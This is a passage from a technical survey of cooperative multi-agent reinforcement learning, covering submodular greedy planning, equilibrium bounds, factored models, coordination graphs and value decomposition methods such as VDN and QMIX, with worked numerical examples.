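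V(x, y) = 1.5/(1 − γ) − 0.5xy/(1 − γ(1 − 2p)²).

The product xy can't be written as a function of x plus a function of y, so the best additive approximation is the constant first term, and its error in every joint state is the coefficient of xy. With γ = 0.9 and drones that never move, the true value is 20 when they are apart and 10 when they are together, while the best sum is 15 in both cases. The error falls from 5 to about 1.2 if p = 0.1 and to 0.5 if p = 0.5, but it never reaches zero, even though the dynamics have no entanglement. This approximation can't be used to decide whether the drones should separate, because it is the same for both arrangements.

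Correlated movement was harmless when rewards were additive, but it changes the expected reward when rewards are coupled. If wind carries each drone to a random site, the team's expected reward is 1.5 when the gusts are independent, 1 when a single gust carries both drones to the same site, and 2 when the drones always land at different sites. Each drone's own next-state probabilities are identical in all three cases, so the test from the previous section cannot distinguish them. With a coupled reward, one must also check whether the agents' movements are correlated across steps that start from the same joint state and action.

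### Planning for one agent at a time

Independence still makes it easy to plan for a single agent. If each teammate follows a fixed policy that uses only its own state, the agent's actions don't affect its teammates' states. The agent can therefore plan over its own states alone, using the team reward averaged over its teammates' states.

Combining such plans into a good joint policy is harder. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* that finding the optimum is NP-hard even for a single step, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case. They study rewards that are monotone, meaning that an extra agent never lowers the reward, and submodular, meaning that an agent adds at least as much to a small team as to a larger team containing it. Coverage has both properties, but the reward for lifting a crate that needs two robots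 is not submodular, because the second robot adds more than the first.

Their algorithm for known dynamics handles the agents in a fixed order:

1. It plans for the first agent as if that agent were alone, working backwards from the last of H steps.
2. It simulates N trajectories of that agent under its finished policy.
3. For each later agent, it estimates the marginal reward, which is how much a given state and action would add to what the earlier agents collect, by averaging over their simulated trajectories. It then plans for that agent and simulates it in turn.

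If one step pays at most 1 and N = ln(2n|S||A|H/δ)/(2ε²), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions per agent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the resulting policy earns at least

V*/2 − εnH.

More samples remove only the second term, so the guarantee remains half of the optimum. For ten agents with 100 states and five actions each, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, reducing that term to 1 takes about 304,000 simulated trajectories per agent, while the joint problem has 10²⁰ states.

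In the proof, an optimal team is added to the greedy team one agent at a time. The combined team earns at least V* because the reward is monotone, so these additions raise the total by at least V* minus the greedy team's value. By submodularity, optimal agent i adds no more at its turn than it would add to greedy agents 1 to i − 1 alone. Greedy agent i maximised that quantity, so it added at least as much, apart from sampling error. The greedy agents' additions sum to the greedy team's value, so that value is at least V* minus itself, and therefore at least V*/2, up to the accumulated sampling error.

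The algorithm can get as little as half the optimal reward, as a small example shows. Two sites, north and south, each give a reward of 1. Drone 1 can reach either site, while drone 2 can reach only the north site or an empty base. If the algorithm plans for drone 1 first and breaks the tie in favour of north, drone 2 can add nothing and the team's total reward is 1 instead of 2. Planning for drone 2 first gives the optimum.

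The benchmark V* includes policies under which every agent reacts to everyone's position, whereas the greedy policies use only each agent's own state. This restriction can lower the team's reward. If wind carries drone 1 to one of two sites at random and drone 2 then chooses where to go, drone 2 can always pick the other site if it sees drone 1, and the team earns 2. If it can't see drone 1, the team earns 1.5 on average. The guarantee of half of V* already accounts for this loss.

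Similar algorithms appeared earlier. In *Planning with Submodular Objective Functions*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) credit Kumar and Zilberstein (2009) with a constant-factor approximation for teams of agents that detect events, and Kumar and colleagues (2017) with an efficient algorithm for problems with submodular rewards and independent transitions.

When the dynamics are unknown, Chen, Qian and colleagues estimate them from experience and add a bonus for rarely tried actions. They measure regret, the accumulated shortfall, against half of the optimum. The leading term of their regret bound over T episodes is of order H²n|S|√(|A|T), so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero, but the guarantee still allows a team to earn only half of the optimum forever. The bound is also loose at practical sample sizes. In the ten-agent example, its leading term falls to 1 per episode only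 after about 800 billion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

### How bad an equilibrium can be

Agents that learn separately may settle on an equilibrium instead of following a planned order. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the reward of the worst equilibrium for a team that moves on a grid and collects the value of all the cells it covers. When every agent receives the team reward, any equilibrium earns at least half of what the best local policies earn, where a local policy uses only the agent's own state. The drone example also attains this bound, at the equilibrium with drone 1 in the north and drone 2 at the base, where neither drone can raise the total alone.

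Changing the reward each agent receives improves the bound. Under one such rule, an agent that covers a cell alone gets the cell's full value, two agents covering the same cell get about 42% each, and three get about 25% each. Every equilibrium then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the team reward achieved by the best local policies.

These bounds come from an inequality on one-step rewards that holds for every pair of joint states and actions. Because the agents' trajectories are independent, averaging preserves the inequality over a whole episode. Good equilibria at each single step do not guarantee a good equilibrium over the episode. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-agent game in which every equilibrium of each step's reward earns at least half of that step's optimum. Each agent's first choice, A or B, determines its state in both later steps. The combined payoffs are 2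 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 4 if both choose B. If each plays A with probability 3/4, neither can gain by deviating, and the team earns 1.75 on average, or 7/16 of the optimum.

One learning algorithm for this setting moves each agent's policy a small step towards its best response, because full steps can make agents miscoordinate. It provably reaches an ε-equilibrium, but the bound on the number of samples it needs contains 1/c⁶, where c is the smallest probability of finding an agent in any given state at any given step. In a test with three agents on a 7 × 7 grid, c is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which puts the bound above 10⁶⁵ samples for ε = 1. The run converged after 50,000 preliminary trajectories and 40 rounds of 800 trajectories each. The bound is therefore not useful for estimating how much data such a team needs.

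### Rewards that depend on the whole trajectory

So far, the team could collect a site's reward again at every step. If a photograph stays useful for a while, the reward for a visit depends on earlier visits, so the total reward is no longer a sum of separate rewards for each step. The best action can then depend on the whole team's history. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, point out that under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant-factor approximation in general, even for one agent that moves deterministically.

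Their guarantee depends on how quickly old visits stop affecting the gain from new ones. The pre-window curvature c_m is the largest fraction by which visits more than m steps old can reduce the gain from a current visit. In their traffic-monitoring example, a road's value drops to zero when a drone observes it and recovers to a fraction 1 − e^(−βℓ) of its full value after ℓ steps, which gives c_m = e^(−β(m+1)). The older measure, total curvature, also counts overlap between drones at the same moment, so it can reach its worst value of 1 even when past visits have no effect.

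The algorithm again plans for one agent at a time, but each agent remembers its last m states. A visit's marginal reward is what it adds to the agent's own remembered visits and to the complete simulated trajectories of the agents before it. With n ≥ 2 agents and enough samples to estimate every marginal reward to within ε, the team earns at least

(1 − c_m)/(2 − c_m) × (J* − 2(n − 1)(H + 1)ε),

where J* is the best value that any policy can achieve using the team's full history. The required number of simulated trajectories grows with 1/ε² and the logarithm of |S|^(m+1), the number of possible local histories.

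At β = 0.4, the guaranteed fraction is 25% without memory and 44% with m = 3, and it can never exceed 50%. Adding memory greatly increases planning time, which grows with |S|^(m+1). With 400 positions and m = 3, there are about 26 billion histories, although a drone that moves at most one grid point per step can produce only about 50,000 of them. If a road never recovers its value, as when a site gives a reward only once per episode, c_m = 1 for every m below H and the guaranteed fraction is zero.

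The proof adds two steps to the proof for step-by-step rewards. Zolfimoselo and colleagues show that a local policy with memory m can reproduce the distribution of any single agent's recent history under the optimal team policy. The gap between J* and the greedy team's value J is therefore at most the sum of the agents' best planning objectives. Those objectives overstate the real gains because each agent ignores its own older visits, but J is at least 1 − c_m times the sum of the objectives. Apart from sampling error, this gives J* − J ≤ J/(1 − c_m), which rearranges to the ratio.

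In simulations with β = 0.4, Zolfimoselo and colleagues compared the algorithm at m = 3 with a policy-gradient method that had 20 times as much computing time. The policy-gradient method earned up to 6% more with 15 or fewer drones, but less with 30. The guarantee is a lower bound on the algorithm's performance, so a method without it can still do better on moderate-sized teams.

### Assigning agents to targets

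A different reward structure allows guarantees of performance that approaches the optimum. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) considers identical agents, such as delivery vehicles, that each incur their own travel costs. At the end, the team also incurs the minimum cost of matching the agents' final positions to a set of targets. As with coverage, two vehicles at the same address serve only one request.

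Let j(s, z) be the lowest expected cost at which a single vehicle starting in s can serve target z. Computing it is a single-agent problem whose size doesn't depend on the fleet. Pezzetti and colleagues prove that, for n vehicles and n targets, the optimal average cost satisfies

J(s₁, …, sₙ) ≤ min over assignments σ of (1/n) Σᵢ j(sᵢ, z_σ(i)).

The right-hand side separates control from coordination. The operator can learn j and a policy for reaching any given target, then find the best assignment with the Hungarian algorithm, which takes time proportional to n³. The cost of sending each vehicle to its assigned target is at most the right-hand side, and the same bound holds if the operator recomputes the assignment at every step.

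With deterministic movement the two sides are equal, so this procedure finds the true optimum. Terpin, Lanzetti and Dörfler had already proved that case. With noise there can be a gap, because the best team policy can assign targets based on where the vehicles end up. Suppose a random event puts each of two vehicles on the left or right side of a river, independently and with equal probability. There is one target on each side, and crossing costs 1. For either target, j = 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 per vehicle. But half of the time the vehicles land on different sides and neither has to cross. Otherwise one crosses, so the optimal average cost is 0.25 per vehicle. If the same event moved both vehicles, they would always land together and the bound would be exact.

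The proof works backwards from the final step, where the two sides are equal by definition. At each earlier step, it replaces an assignment chosen after the noise is known with one chosen before, which cannot lower the expected cost. Once the assignment no longer depends on the noise, one can choose the best action for each vehicle-target pair separately, which gives the single-agent Bellman equation for j.

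Pezzetti and colleagues bound the gap by the sum of L × D over all steps. D is the largest expected distance between two independent next states that follow from the same state and action, and L is the most that j at the next step can change per unit of distance. In the river example, the bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.25. The method is therefore guaranteed to come within an additive error of the optimum, rather than a fixed fraction of it, and this error vanishes with the noise. The guarantee assumes that j is known exactly. If a learned estimate of j is off by at most η for every pair, using it to choose the assignment adds at most 2η to the average cost. Errors in the learned driving policy add to this.

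The single-agent problem was much easier to learn in experiments. In a noisy grid world, the method reached 99% of targets with up to 128 agents. MAPPO, a standard method that trains the agents jointly, did not reach 70% with eight agents in two billion interactions. On a simulated road network of southern Manhattan, policies trained with 20 vehicles cut median travel time by 15% to 21% compared with fixed shortest-path routes, for fleets of 1 to 100 vehicles. Most of this gain comes from better routing, since the reduction was already 14.8% with a single vehicle, where there is no assignment decision to make.

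### When agents block, push or delay one another

None of the fixed-fraction guarantees holds when agents interfere strongly with each other's movement. Suppose two drones start equally far from a doorway that jams whenever both try to enter at once, with one site for each of them beyond it. If each drone's route is planned as if it flew alone, both fly straight to the doorway, jam on every attempt, and earn nothing. Both would get through if one waited a step. The guarantee of half the optimum fails because its proof assumes that the optimal team can be added to the greedy one without changing where any agent goes. The trajectory result relies on the same step, and the equilibrium bounds also need independent trajectories.

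For weak interference, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs*, define δ as the largest total variation distance by which teammates can change any agent's next-state distribution. The definition also conditions on where the teammates move, so it captures correlated noise. Their algorithm replaces the true dynamics with independent ones and improves one agent's policy at a time until no agent can improve. For monotone submodular rewards, their bounds together imply a long-run average reward of at least

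J*/2 − 3R_max λnδ,

where J* is the best that local policies can achieve, R_max is the largest one-step reward, and λ measures how strongly small changes in the transitions affect long-run behaviour. With ten agents, R_max = 1 and λ = 5, the bound is positive only if δ is below about 0.003.

Actual losses can be far smaller. Sahabandu and colleagues tested teams of two to four robots whose moves succeed less often when they crowd together, and obtained 91% to 100% of the optimum. In a patrolling task with two or three units, the figure was above 99%. These problems were small enough to solve exactly, so the results don't show how the loss grows with team size.

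The separation principle also degrades gradually at first as agents' movements become less independent. Pezzetti and colleagues show that planning with an independent model adds at most 2 Σ (d + Lε) to the noise gap, where, at each step, d is the expected error in the running cost and ε is the largest error in an agent's predicted next position. If the model misplaces a vehicle by up to 0.02 blocks per step over 100 steps, and each block costs 1, the extra loss is at most 4 per vehicle. They explicitly exclude collisions and strong interactions. Their Manhattan simulation treats congestion as a random effect on travel times, so its success with 100 vehicles does not show that the method would work for a fleet large enough to cause its own traffic jams.

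## Factorising the model or the team value, and the cost of error

Agents that block or delay one another don't have independent transitions, but each may respond to only a few others at each step. A factored Markov decision process describes such systems. Its state consists of several variables, and the next value of each depends on a small set of current variables, called its scope. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a ring of computers. A working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 if its upstream neighbour works, and with probability 0.475 if the neighbour has failed. A ring of 40 machines has about 1.1 trillion states, but 160 probabilities, four per machine, describe its dynamics when nobody intervenes.

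A factored model reduces the amount of data a learner needs. Reducing the computation usually also requires a factored value function, which a factored model doesn't guarantee.

### Learning an approximately factored model

Few real systems factor exactly. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, therefore treat factorisation as an approximation with a measurable error. They divide the state variables into K groups, choose a scope Z_k of state and action variables for each group, and replace the true dynamics with

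P̂(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s′[1] | x[Z₁]) × … × P_K(s′[K] | x[Z_K]).

Here s′[k] is the next state of group k, and x[Z_k] holds the current values of the variables in its scope. The reward becomes a sum of terms, each with its own scope. The product ignores any influence from outside a group's scope and any correlation between the groups' next states.

Their main example is a battery at a wind farm. The state consists of the wind power, the electricity price and the battery's charge, and the action is how much to charge or discharge. The factored model predicts the next wind power and the next price each from its own current value, and the next charge from the current charge and the action. It leaves out the weak effect of wind on price.

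The learner has a simulator that can start from any state and action. To estimate one factor, it fixes every variable outside the scope at a default value and simulates N steps from each combination of values inside the scope. Each simulated step produces a next value for every variable, so one sample can be used for several factors. If one scope contains another, the data for the larger scope also cover the smaller one. If two scopes don't overlap, the learner can go through both lists of combinations at once, repeating the shorter list until the longer one is finished. Finding the grouping of scopes that needs the fewest samples is closely related to graph colouring, the problem of using as few colours as possible to give connected nodes different colours.

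Suppose ten agents each have five local states and five actions, and each depends only on itself. Every scope then has 25 combinations of state and action, and 25 starting points are enough to cover all ten agents. The joint problem has about 95 trillion combinations.

Lu and colleagues' model-based algorithm multiplies the estimated factors and runs value iteration on the product. The product is itself a valid transition model, so the Bellman update remains a contraction and the algorithm converges however poor the factorisation is. Factorisation errors do change the values it converges to.

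Their model-free algorithm is a form of Q-learning that builds each next joint state by combining the groups' next values from different samples. To reduce noise, it keeps a reference Q-function whose Bellman update it has averaged over many samples. At each step, it uses new samples only to estimate how the current Q-function's update differs from the reference's. This difference varies less than the update itself when the two functions are close.

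With rewards between 0 and 1, both algorithms guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

largest error in Q_tot ≤ ε + γΔ_P/(1 − γ)² + Δ_R/(1 − γ),

where Δ_P and Δ_R are the errors in the factored transitions and rewards. The first term is statistical. Apart from logarithmic factors and the cost of learning the rewards, it requires a number of samples proportional to M/(ε²(1 − γ)³). Without factorisation, M is the number of joint state-action pairs. With it, M is the total size of the κ largest scopes, where κ is the number of groups that sample sharing leaves. Halving ε takes four times as much data. The other two terms are the factorisation bias, and no amount of data reduces them. At γ = 0.9 they equal 90Δ_P and 10Δ_R, and at γ = 0.99 they equal 9,900Δ_P and 100Δ_R.

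Lu and colleagues define Δ_P as the largest error in the probability of any single next state, but the bound can fail under that definition. Suppose a variable has 1,000 values, and a switch that never changes determines whether its next value is drawn uniformly from the upper 500 (on) or the lower 500 (off). The reward is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. If the variable's scope omits the switch, no single probability is off by more than 0.002, so at γ = 0.9 the bound on the bias is 0.18. The true discounted reward after the first step is 9 with the switch on and 0 with it off. A model without the switch must predict the same value for both, so it is off by at least 4.5 in one case. The bound holds if Δ_P is the largest total variation distance between the true and approximate next-state distributions, so this is the quantity to measure in practice.

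Both algorithms also keep an entry for every joint state and action. The ten agents above need only 25 starting points for sampling, but each sweep of value iteration still updates 95 trillion entries. The theorems therefore remove the exponential growth in data but not in computation. They also assume a single learner that controls the simulator, rather than agents that learn separately.

### How wide to make the scopes

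Suppose the wind farm has 20 levels of wind, 20 of price and 10 of charge, with five possible actions. The scopes for wind, price and storage contain 20, 20 and 50 combinations. They don't overlap, so M is 50. Adding wind to the price scope gives it 400 combinations, and M rises to 400. The unfactored model has 20,000 combinations. Suppose also that wind changes the distribution of the next price by at most 0.002 in total variation and that everything else factors exactly. At γ = 0.9, the narrow scopes have a bias of up to 0.18, while the wider ones have none. Setting the constants and logarithms in the bound to 1 gives the following error bounds, for values that range from 0 to 10.

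| Samples | Narrow scopes | Wind added to price scope | No factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 5 million | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.0 |
| 50 million | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

The narrow scopes are better below about five million samples and worse above. But widening a scope doesn't always require many more samples. With seven levels each of wind and price, the wider scope would have 49 combinations, fewer than the storage scope already has, and with sample sharing it would need no extra samples.

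Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with four state variables of five values each, whose dynamics did not factor exactly. Across 200 trials, four separate groups gave the smallest error when data were scarce, two groups did with an intermediate amount of data, and the unfactored model did with the most data.

Lu and colleagues also tested a version of the wind farm problem with 10,000 state-action pairs and 60,000 samples. Over 3,000 time steps, the policy from the factored model had 19.3% lower penalty costs than the policy from an unfactored model. The unfactored model had only about six samples per pair, so this result shows the benefit of factorisation when data are scarce. The researchers note that a wind farm would typically take a year to collect that much data. Its operator also couldn't reset the wind and the price to chosen values, even though the theorems require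 this.

### Why a factored model need not have a factored value

Three machines stand in a line, and xᵢ is 1 if machine i works and 0 if it has failed. The state of machine 1 never changes. Each of the other two works at the next step exactly when both it and the machine before it work now, so x₂′ = x₁x₂ and x₃′ = x₂x₃. The team earns 1 at each step in which machine 3 works. Each machine's next state depends on at most two variables, and the reward depends on one.

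The reward now is x₃. One step later it is x₂x₃, and from the second step on it is x₁x₂x₃, because a failure of machine 1 takes two steps to reach machine 3. With γ = 0.9, the value is

V = x₃ + 0.9x₂x₃ + 8.1x₁x₂x₃.

The largest term involves all three variables. Guestrin and colleagues give the general rule that a function's expected next value depends on every variable that affects the variables in that function. Each further step can therefore add more variables. In a line of 40 machines, the value of keeping the last one running would depend on all 40.

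A sum of functions with the same scopes as the model, one of (x₁, x₂) and one of (x₂, x₃), can't represent this value. When x₂ = 1, any such sum must satisfy V(1,1,1) + V(0,1,0) = V(0,1,1) + V(1,1,0). The true values give 10 on the left and 1.9 on the right. The gap of 8.1 is spread over four values, so even the best sum is off by about 2.0 on at least one of them. Adding a function of (x₁, x₃) still leaves an error of about 1.0.

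More elaborate function classes don't solve the problem in general. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) construct factored processes with linear rewards whose optimal policies and value functions have no succinct representation in any standard parametric form. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, find a broad class of problems in which polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits can compute the transitions and rewards, but constant-depth circuits for the optimal Q-function need exponential size. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) therefore assumes directly that the true value functions are sums of functions with small scopes.

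If that assumption holds only approximately, one can still measure the error after planning. Guestrin and colleagues approximate the value with a weighted sum of local functions. They choose the weights to minimise the largest gap β between the approximate value and its Bellman update under the current policy. The Bellman update contracts this same measure of distance, so their method avoids the mismatch that can make least-squares fitting diverge. If their policy iteration settles on one policy, that policy loses at most 2γβ/(1 − γ) compared with the optimum. At γ = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.9. The algorithm might cycle between policies, but it converged in all their experiments, which included problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states.

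### Which agents a value depends on

The spread of dependence can stop before it reaches the whole team. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how to find the agents that matter to the value of agent i's own reward. Their method uses three graphs, which record who affects whose movement, who observes whom, and who affects whose reward. These graphs define a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others over time. The method traces influences backwards:

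1. Start with the agents whose states or actions enter agent i's reward.
2. Add every agent that affects the movement of an agent already in the set, and every agent that one of them observes, because observations determine later actions.
3. Repeat until no new agent appears or the search reaches the end of the horizon.

The result is agent i's value dependency set. Syed and Bai prove that the agent's action-value function depends only on the states and actions of agents in this set, so leaving out the other agents causes no error.

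The set of agents whose data a value estimate needs can include the whole team even when each graph is sparse. Suppose five agents stand in a line, each earning a reward that depends only on its own state and action. If each agent's movement also depends on the agent to its right, the third agent's set is {3, 4, 5}. If movements are instead independent but each agent observes the agent to its left, the third agent's set is {1, 2, 3}, because what it sees affects where it goes. With both links, every agent's set contains all five. Giving agents more information during execution can therefore enlarge the sets needed during training.

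When the sets are too large, Syed and Bai count only influences that can reach the reward within κ time steps. One test used a building with 40 temperature zones on two floors, where the exact sets separate the floors. The final return, averaged over 15 runs, was −161 with exact sets, −174 with κ = 2 and −1,312 for MADDPG, a standard method in which each agent's value estimate uses information about the whole team. In a ring of 40 warehouses, where every exact set is the whole team, the returns were −13.7 with exact sets, −13.7 with κ = 2 and −18.1 for MADDPG. The exact method leaves out no agents here, so its advantage over MADDPG must come from something else, perhaps from learning a separate value for each agent's own reward. The truncated version learned faster than the exact one, and its performance fell as κ increased.

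Syed and Bai prove that, under some conditions, their policy gradient estimates have lower variance than centralised ones, but they don't prove that training converges. The truncation also has no error bound unless influence fades quickly enough with distance.

### Choosing a joint action on a coordination graph

If each agent's value depends on only a few others, Q_tot is a sum of local terms. A coordination graph has one node per agent and connects agents that share a term. In the common pairwise form, each edge has a table with one entry for every pair of actions, given the current state. In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Boehmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020) replace the tables with neural networks trained by Q-learning.

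The graph must fit Q_tot, and the machine example shows that it can fail to do so even when every reward and transition is local. The comparison of sums in that example also detects a missing edge between two agents. With all other agents' actions fixed, each of these two agents chooses L or R. If Q(L, L) + Q(R, R) and Q(L, R) + Q(R, L) differ by D, every graph without that edge has an error of at least D/4.

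With a suitable graph, variable elimination finds the best joint action exactly. Suppose ten agents form a chain and have five actions each. The algorithm first finds and records agent 1's best reply to each of agent 2's five actions. It adds the values of these replies to the table that agent 2 shares with agent 3, which eliminates agent 1. It then eliminates agents 2 to 9 in the same way. Agent 10 takes its best action, and the others look up their recorded replies in reverse order. This requires checking 9 × 25 = 225 pairs of actions, whereas an exhaustive search would check 9,765,625 joint actions.

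In other graphs, the agent being eliminated may have several neighbours. Its best reply then depends on all of their actions, so eliminating it creates a new table that connects them. The induced width is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has when it is eliminated. If each agent has five actions, eliminating one with w neighbours means checking 5^(w+1) combinations.

| Ten agents, five actions | Tables | Entries | Induced width | Combinations in the largest step |
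|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 225 | 1 | 25 |
| Ring | 10 | 250 | 2 | 125 |
| Fully connected | 45 | 1,125 | 9 | 9,765,625 |

The fully connected graph needs little memory, but eliminating its first agent requires considering every joint action. Having few neighbours per agent doesn't guarantee a small width. In a 10 × 10 grid, no agent has more than four neighbours, but the width is 10, so the largest step involves about 49 million action combinations.

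The order of elimination also affects the amount of computation. In a star with one hub and nine outer agents, removing the outer agents first requires checking 25 combinations for each, while removing the hub first requires checking all 9,765,625. Guestrin and colleagues note that finding the best order is NP-hard, although good heuristics exist. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) orders the agents by their number of neighbours.

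### Message passing and loops

Max-plus avoids the large tables. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, describe it as the decision-making counterpart of belief propagation, a method for computing probabilities in networks. Agent i repeatedly sends each neighbour j the message

m_ij(a_j) = max over a_i of [ f_ij(a_i, a_j) + Σ m_ki(a_i) ],

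where f_ij is their shared table and the sum runs over i's other neighbours k. The message tells j how much the part of the team behind i can earn for each of j's actions. With five actions, computing it takes 25 combinations however many neighbours i has. Each agent then chooses the action with the highest total of incoming messages.

On a tree, the messages stop changing after finitely many rounds and give the same results as variable elimination. Garrido-Merchán describes the computation as two sweeps. On a graph with loops, an agent's own message can travel around a loop and return as if it were new information, and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

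Message passing can fail with only three robots sharing two radio channels. Each pair earns 1 if its members use different channels, and robot 1 earns an extra 0.2 on channel B. The best total is 2.2, with robot 1 on B and at least one other robot on A. If all messages start at zero and every robot updates at once, the messages repeat every six rounds, and robot 1 favours B in three rounds and A in three. Damping, which averages each new message with the old one, makes the messages settle, but at a point where every robot is indifferent between the channels. If all three break the tie the same way, they earn 0 on A or 0.2 on B. Variable elimination would find the optimum with a table of only eight combinations.

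Either method also has to run every time the team acts. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) says that message passing needs too much computation and communication to be practical in most applications with limited resources, and proposes learning sparser graphs. Q-learning adds more computation because its targets contain a maximum over the next joint action.

One way to avoid the joint maximum during training is to let each pair of agents learn as if it were alone. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the pairs' Q-functions converge if transitions are independent, rewards are sums over pairs, and every pair visits all its states and actions infinitely often. They bound the error in Q_tot by

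β/(1 − γ) + ε_MS/(1 − γ) + O(1/√n),

where n is the number of samples. In this bound, β is the error from learning the pairs separately and ε_MS is the error from message passing. The message-passing error is zero on trees, and β is zero if no agent belongs to two pairs.

When pairs overlap, β can be large even on a tree. Suppose agent 2 belongs to two pairs, and one pair earns 1 when agent 2 goes left while the other earns 1 when agent 2 goes right. Each pair learns that it can earn 1 at every step, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. Their Q-values for either action add up to 19, but the team can earn only 1 per step, so the true value is 10. More data would only bring the learner's estimate closer to 19.

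Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested their method on teams of up to ten agents that had to cover landmarks without colliding, with an edge between every pair of agents. With three agents, it reached 70–82% coverage at 93–99% safety, a combination none of the five comparison methods achieved. With ten agents, MAPPO matched its coverage at some settings, but MAPPO's results varied more between evaluation runs. The theorem doesn't fully cover this task, because the coverage reward depends on which agent is nearest to each landmark, and with three or more agents such a reward is not a sum over pairs.

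## Checking that individual choices agree with the best joint choice

Agents that can't communicate can't run variable elimination or max-plus when they act, so each has to maximise its own value function Q_i separately. Under the individual-global-max (IGM) condition, these separate choices together maximise Q_tot. IGM also reduces the computation needed for training, because Q-learning needs the maximum of Q_tot at every update and the learner can find it one agent at a time.

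### Two versions of the condition

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, define IGM by the equation

argmax Q_tot(s, a) = (argmax Q₁(s, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(s, aₙ)).

The equation is unambiguous when every maximum is unique, but it can be read in two ways when there are ties. Let M be the set of joint actions that maximise Q_tot, and let M_i be the set of actions that maximise Q_i. The inclusion version requires only that M₁ × … × Mₙ lie inside M, which is enough for the team to act optimally however each agent breaks its ties. The equality version requires M = M₁ × … × Mₙ, so every best joint action must also be a combination of individual best actions.

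The XOR game shows the difference. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the team earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 otherwise. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) adopts the equality version and proves that no value decomposition can represent Q_tot in this game. If agent 1 strictly prefers action 1, then every best joint action must have agent 1 playing 1, but (2, 1) is also a best joint action. The same argument rules out any other strict preference. If neither agent has a preference, all four joint actions must be equally good, but two are worth 1 and two are worth 0.

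The theorem holds for networks of any size, whether or not the agents share parameters, but it depends on the equality version and on an exact tie. The inclusion version holds if agent 1 prefers action 1 and agent 2 prefers action 2, because their choices then form one of the two best joint actions. Lowering the payoff of (2, 1) from 1 to 0.999 would make the equality version satisfiable too.

### When suitable individual functions exist

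Suppose every agent sees the full state and each state has a unique best joint action a*. We can give each agent the value 1 for its own part of a* and 0 for every other action. Each agent's only best action is then its part of a*, so both versions of IGM hold. If several joint actions tie for best, choosing one of them as a* satisfies the inclusion version. The construction requires no assumptions about rewards, transitions or the number of agents.

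A fully observed task therefore can't violate the inclusion version by itself. When a team with full observation fails to choose the best joint action, the cause is a function class that can't represent the values, a tie that the agents break inconsistently, or training that found the wrong functions. Partial observation adds another cause. Suppose the team earns a reward of 1 if both agents match a left or right signal that only agent 1 sees. Agent 2's function must rank the actions the same way for both signals, so it is wrong for one of them.

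In *Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dou, Kuba and Yang (2022) call games in which value decomposition is valid "decomposable games", and prove that fitted Q-iteration leads to an optimal Q-function in them. Under the inclusion version, every fully observed game would be decomposable if the only requirement were that suitable individual functions exist. The term is therefore useful for judging a system only if it also restricts the form of Q_tot.

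For example, the optimal Q_tot is a sum of functions Q_i(s, a_i) if the reward is also a sum of this form and one agent, drawn at random at each step, determines the next state. The expected value of the next state is then an average of terms that each depend on one agent's action. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the earlier case of separate subteams shows.

### Four ways to build the team value

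Value decomposition methods differ in which functions Q_tot they can represent and how strictly they enforce IGM. The table assumes full observation and networks large enough to represent any function each method's design permits.

| Method | Construction | IGM | Possible Q_tot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | Sum of individual values | Equality | Sums of one function per agent |
| QMIX | Function that never decreases in any individual value | Inclusion | Each agent's actions keep one ranking, whatever the others do |
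| QTRAN | Unrestricted Q_tot, with penalties for disagreement | Inclusion if all penalties are zero | Any |
| QPLEX | Highest value minus weighted individual shortfalls | Equality | Any whose set of best joint actions is a product M₁ × … × Mₙ |

VDN, the value-decomposition network of Sunehag and colleagues, trains the sum of the Q_i on the team reward. Each Q_i may depend on the full state, so additivity requires only that, in a given state, the gain from changing one agent's action does not depend on what the others do.

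*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a mixing network whose weights are non-negative. A second network computes these weights from the state, so the values can combine differently in different states. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that mixing preserves the order of an agent's actions while the others' actions stay fixed. QMIX can represent a reward of 1 that two robots receive only if both lift a crate, which a sum can't. It can't represent a case in which agent 1's better action is A when its teammate plays A and B when its teammate plays B.

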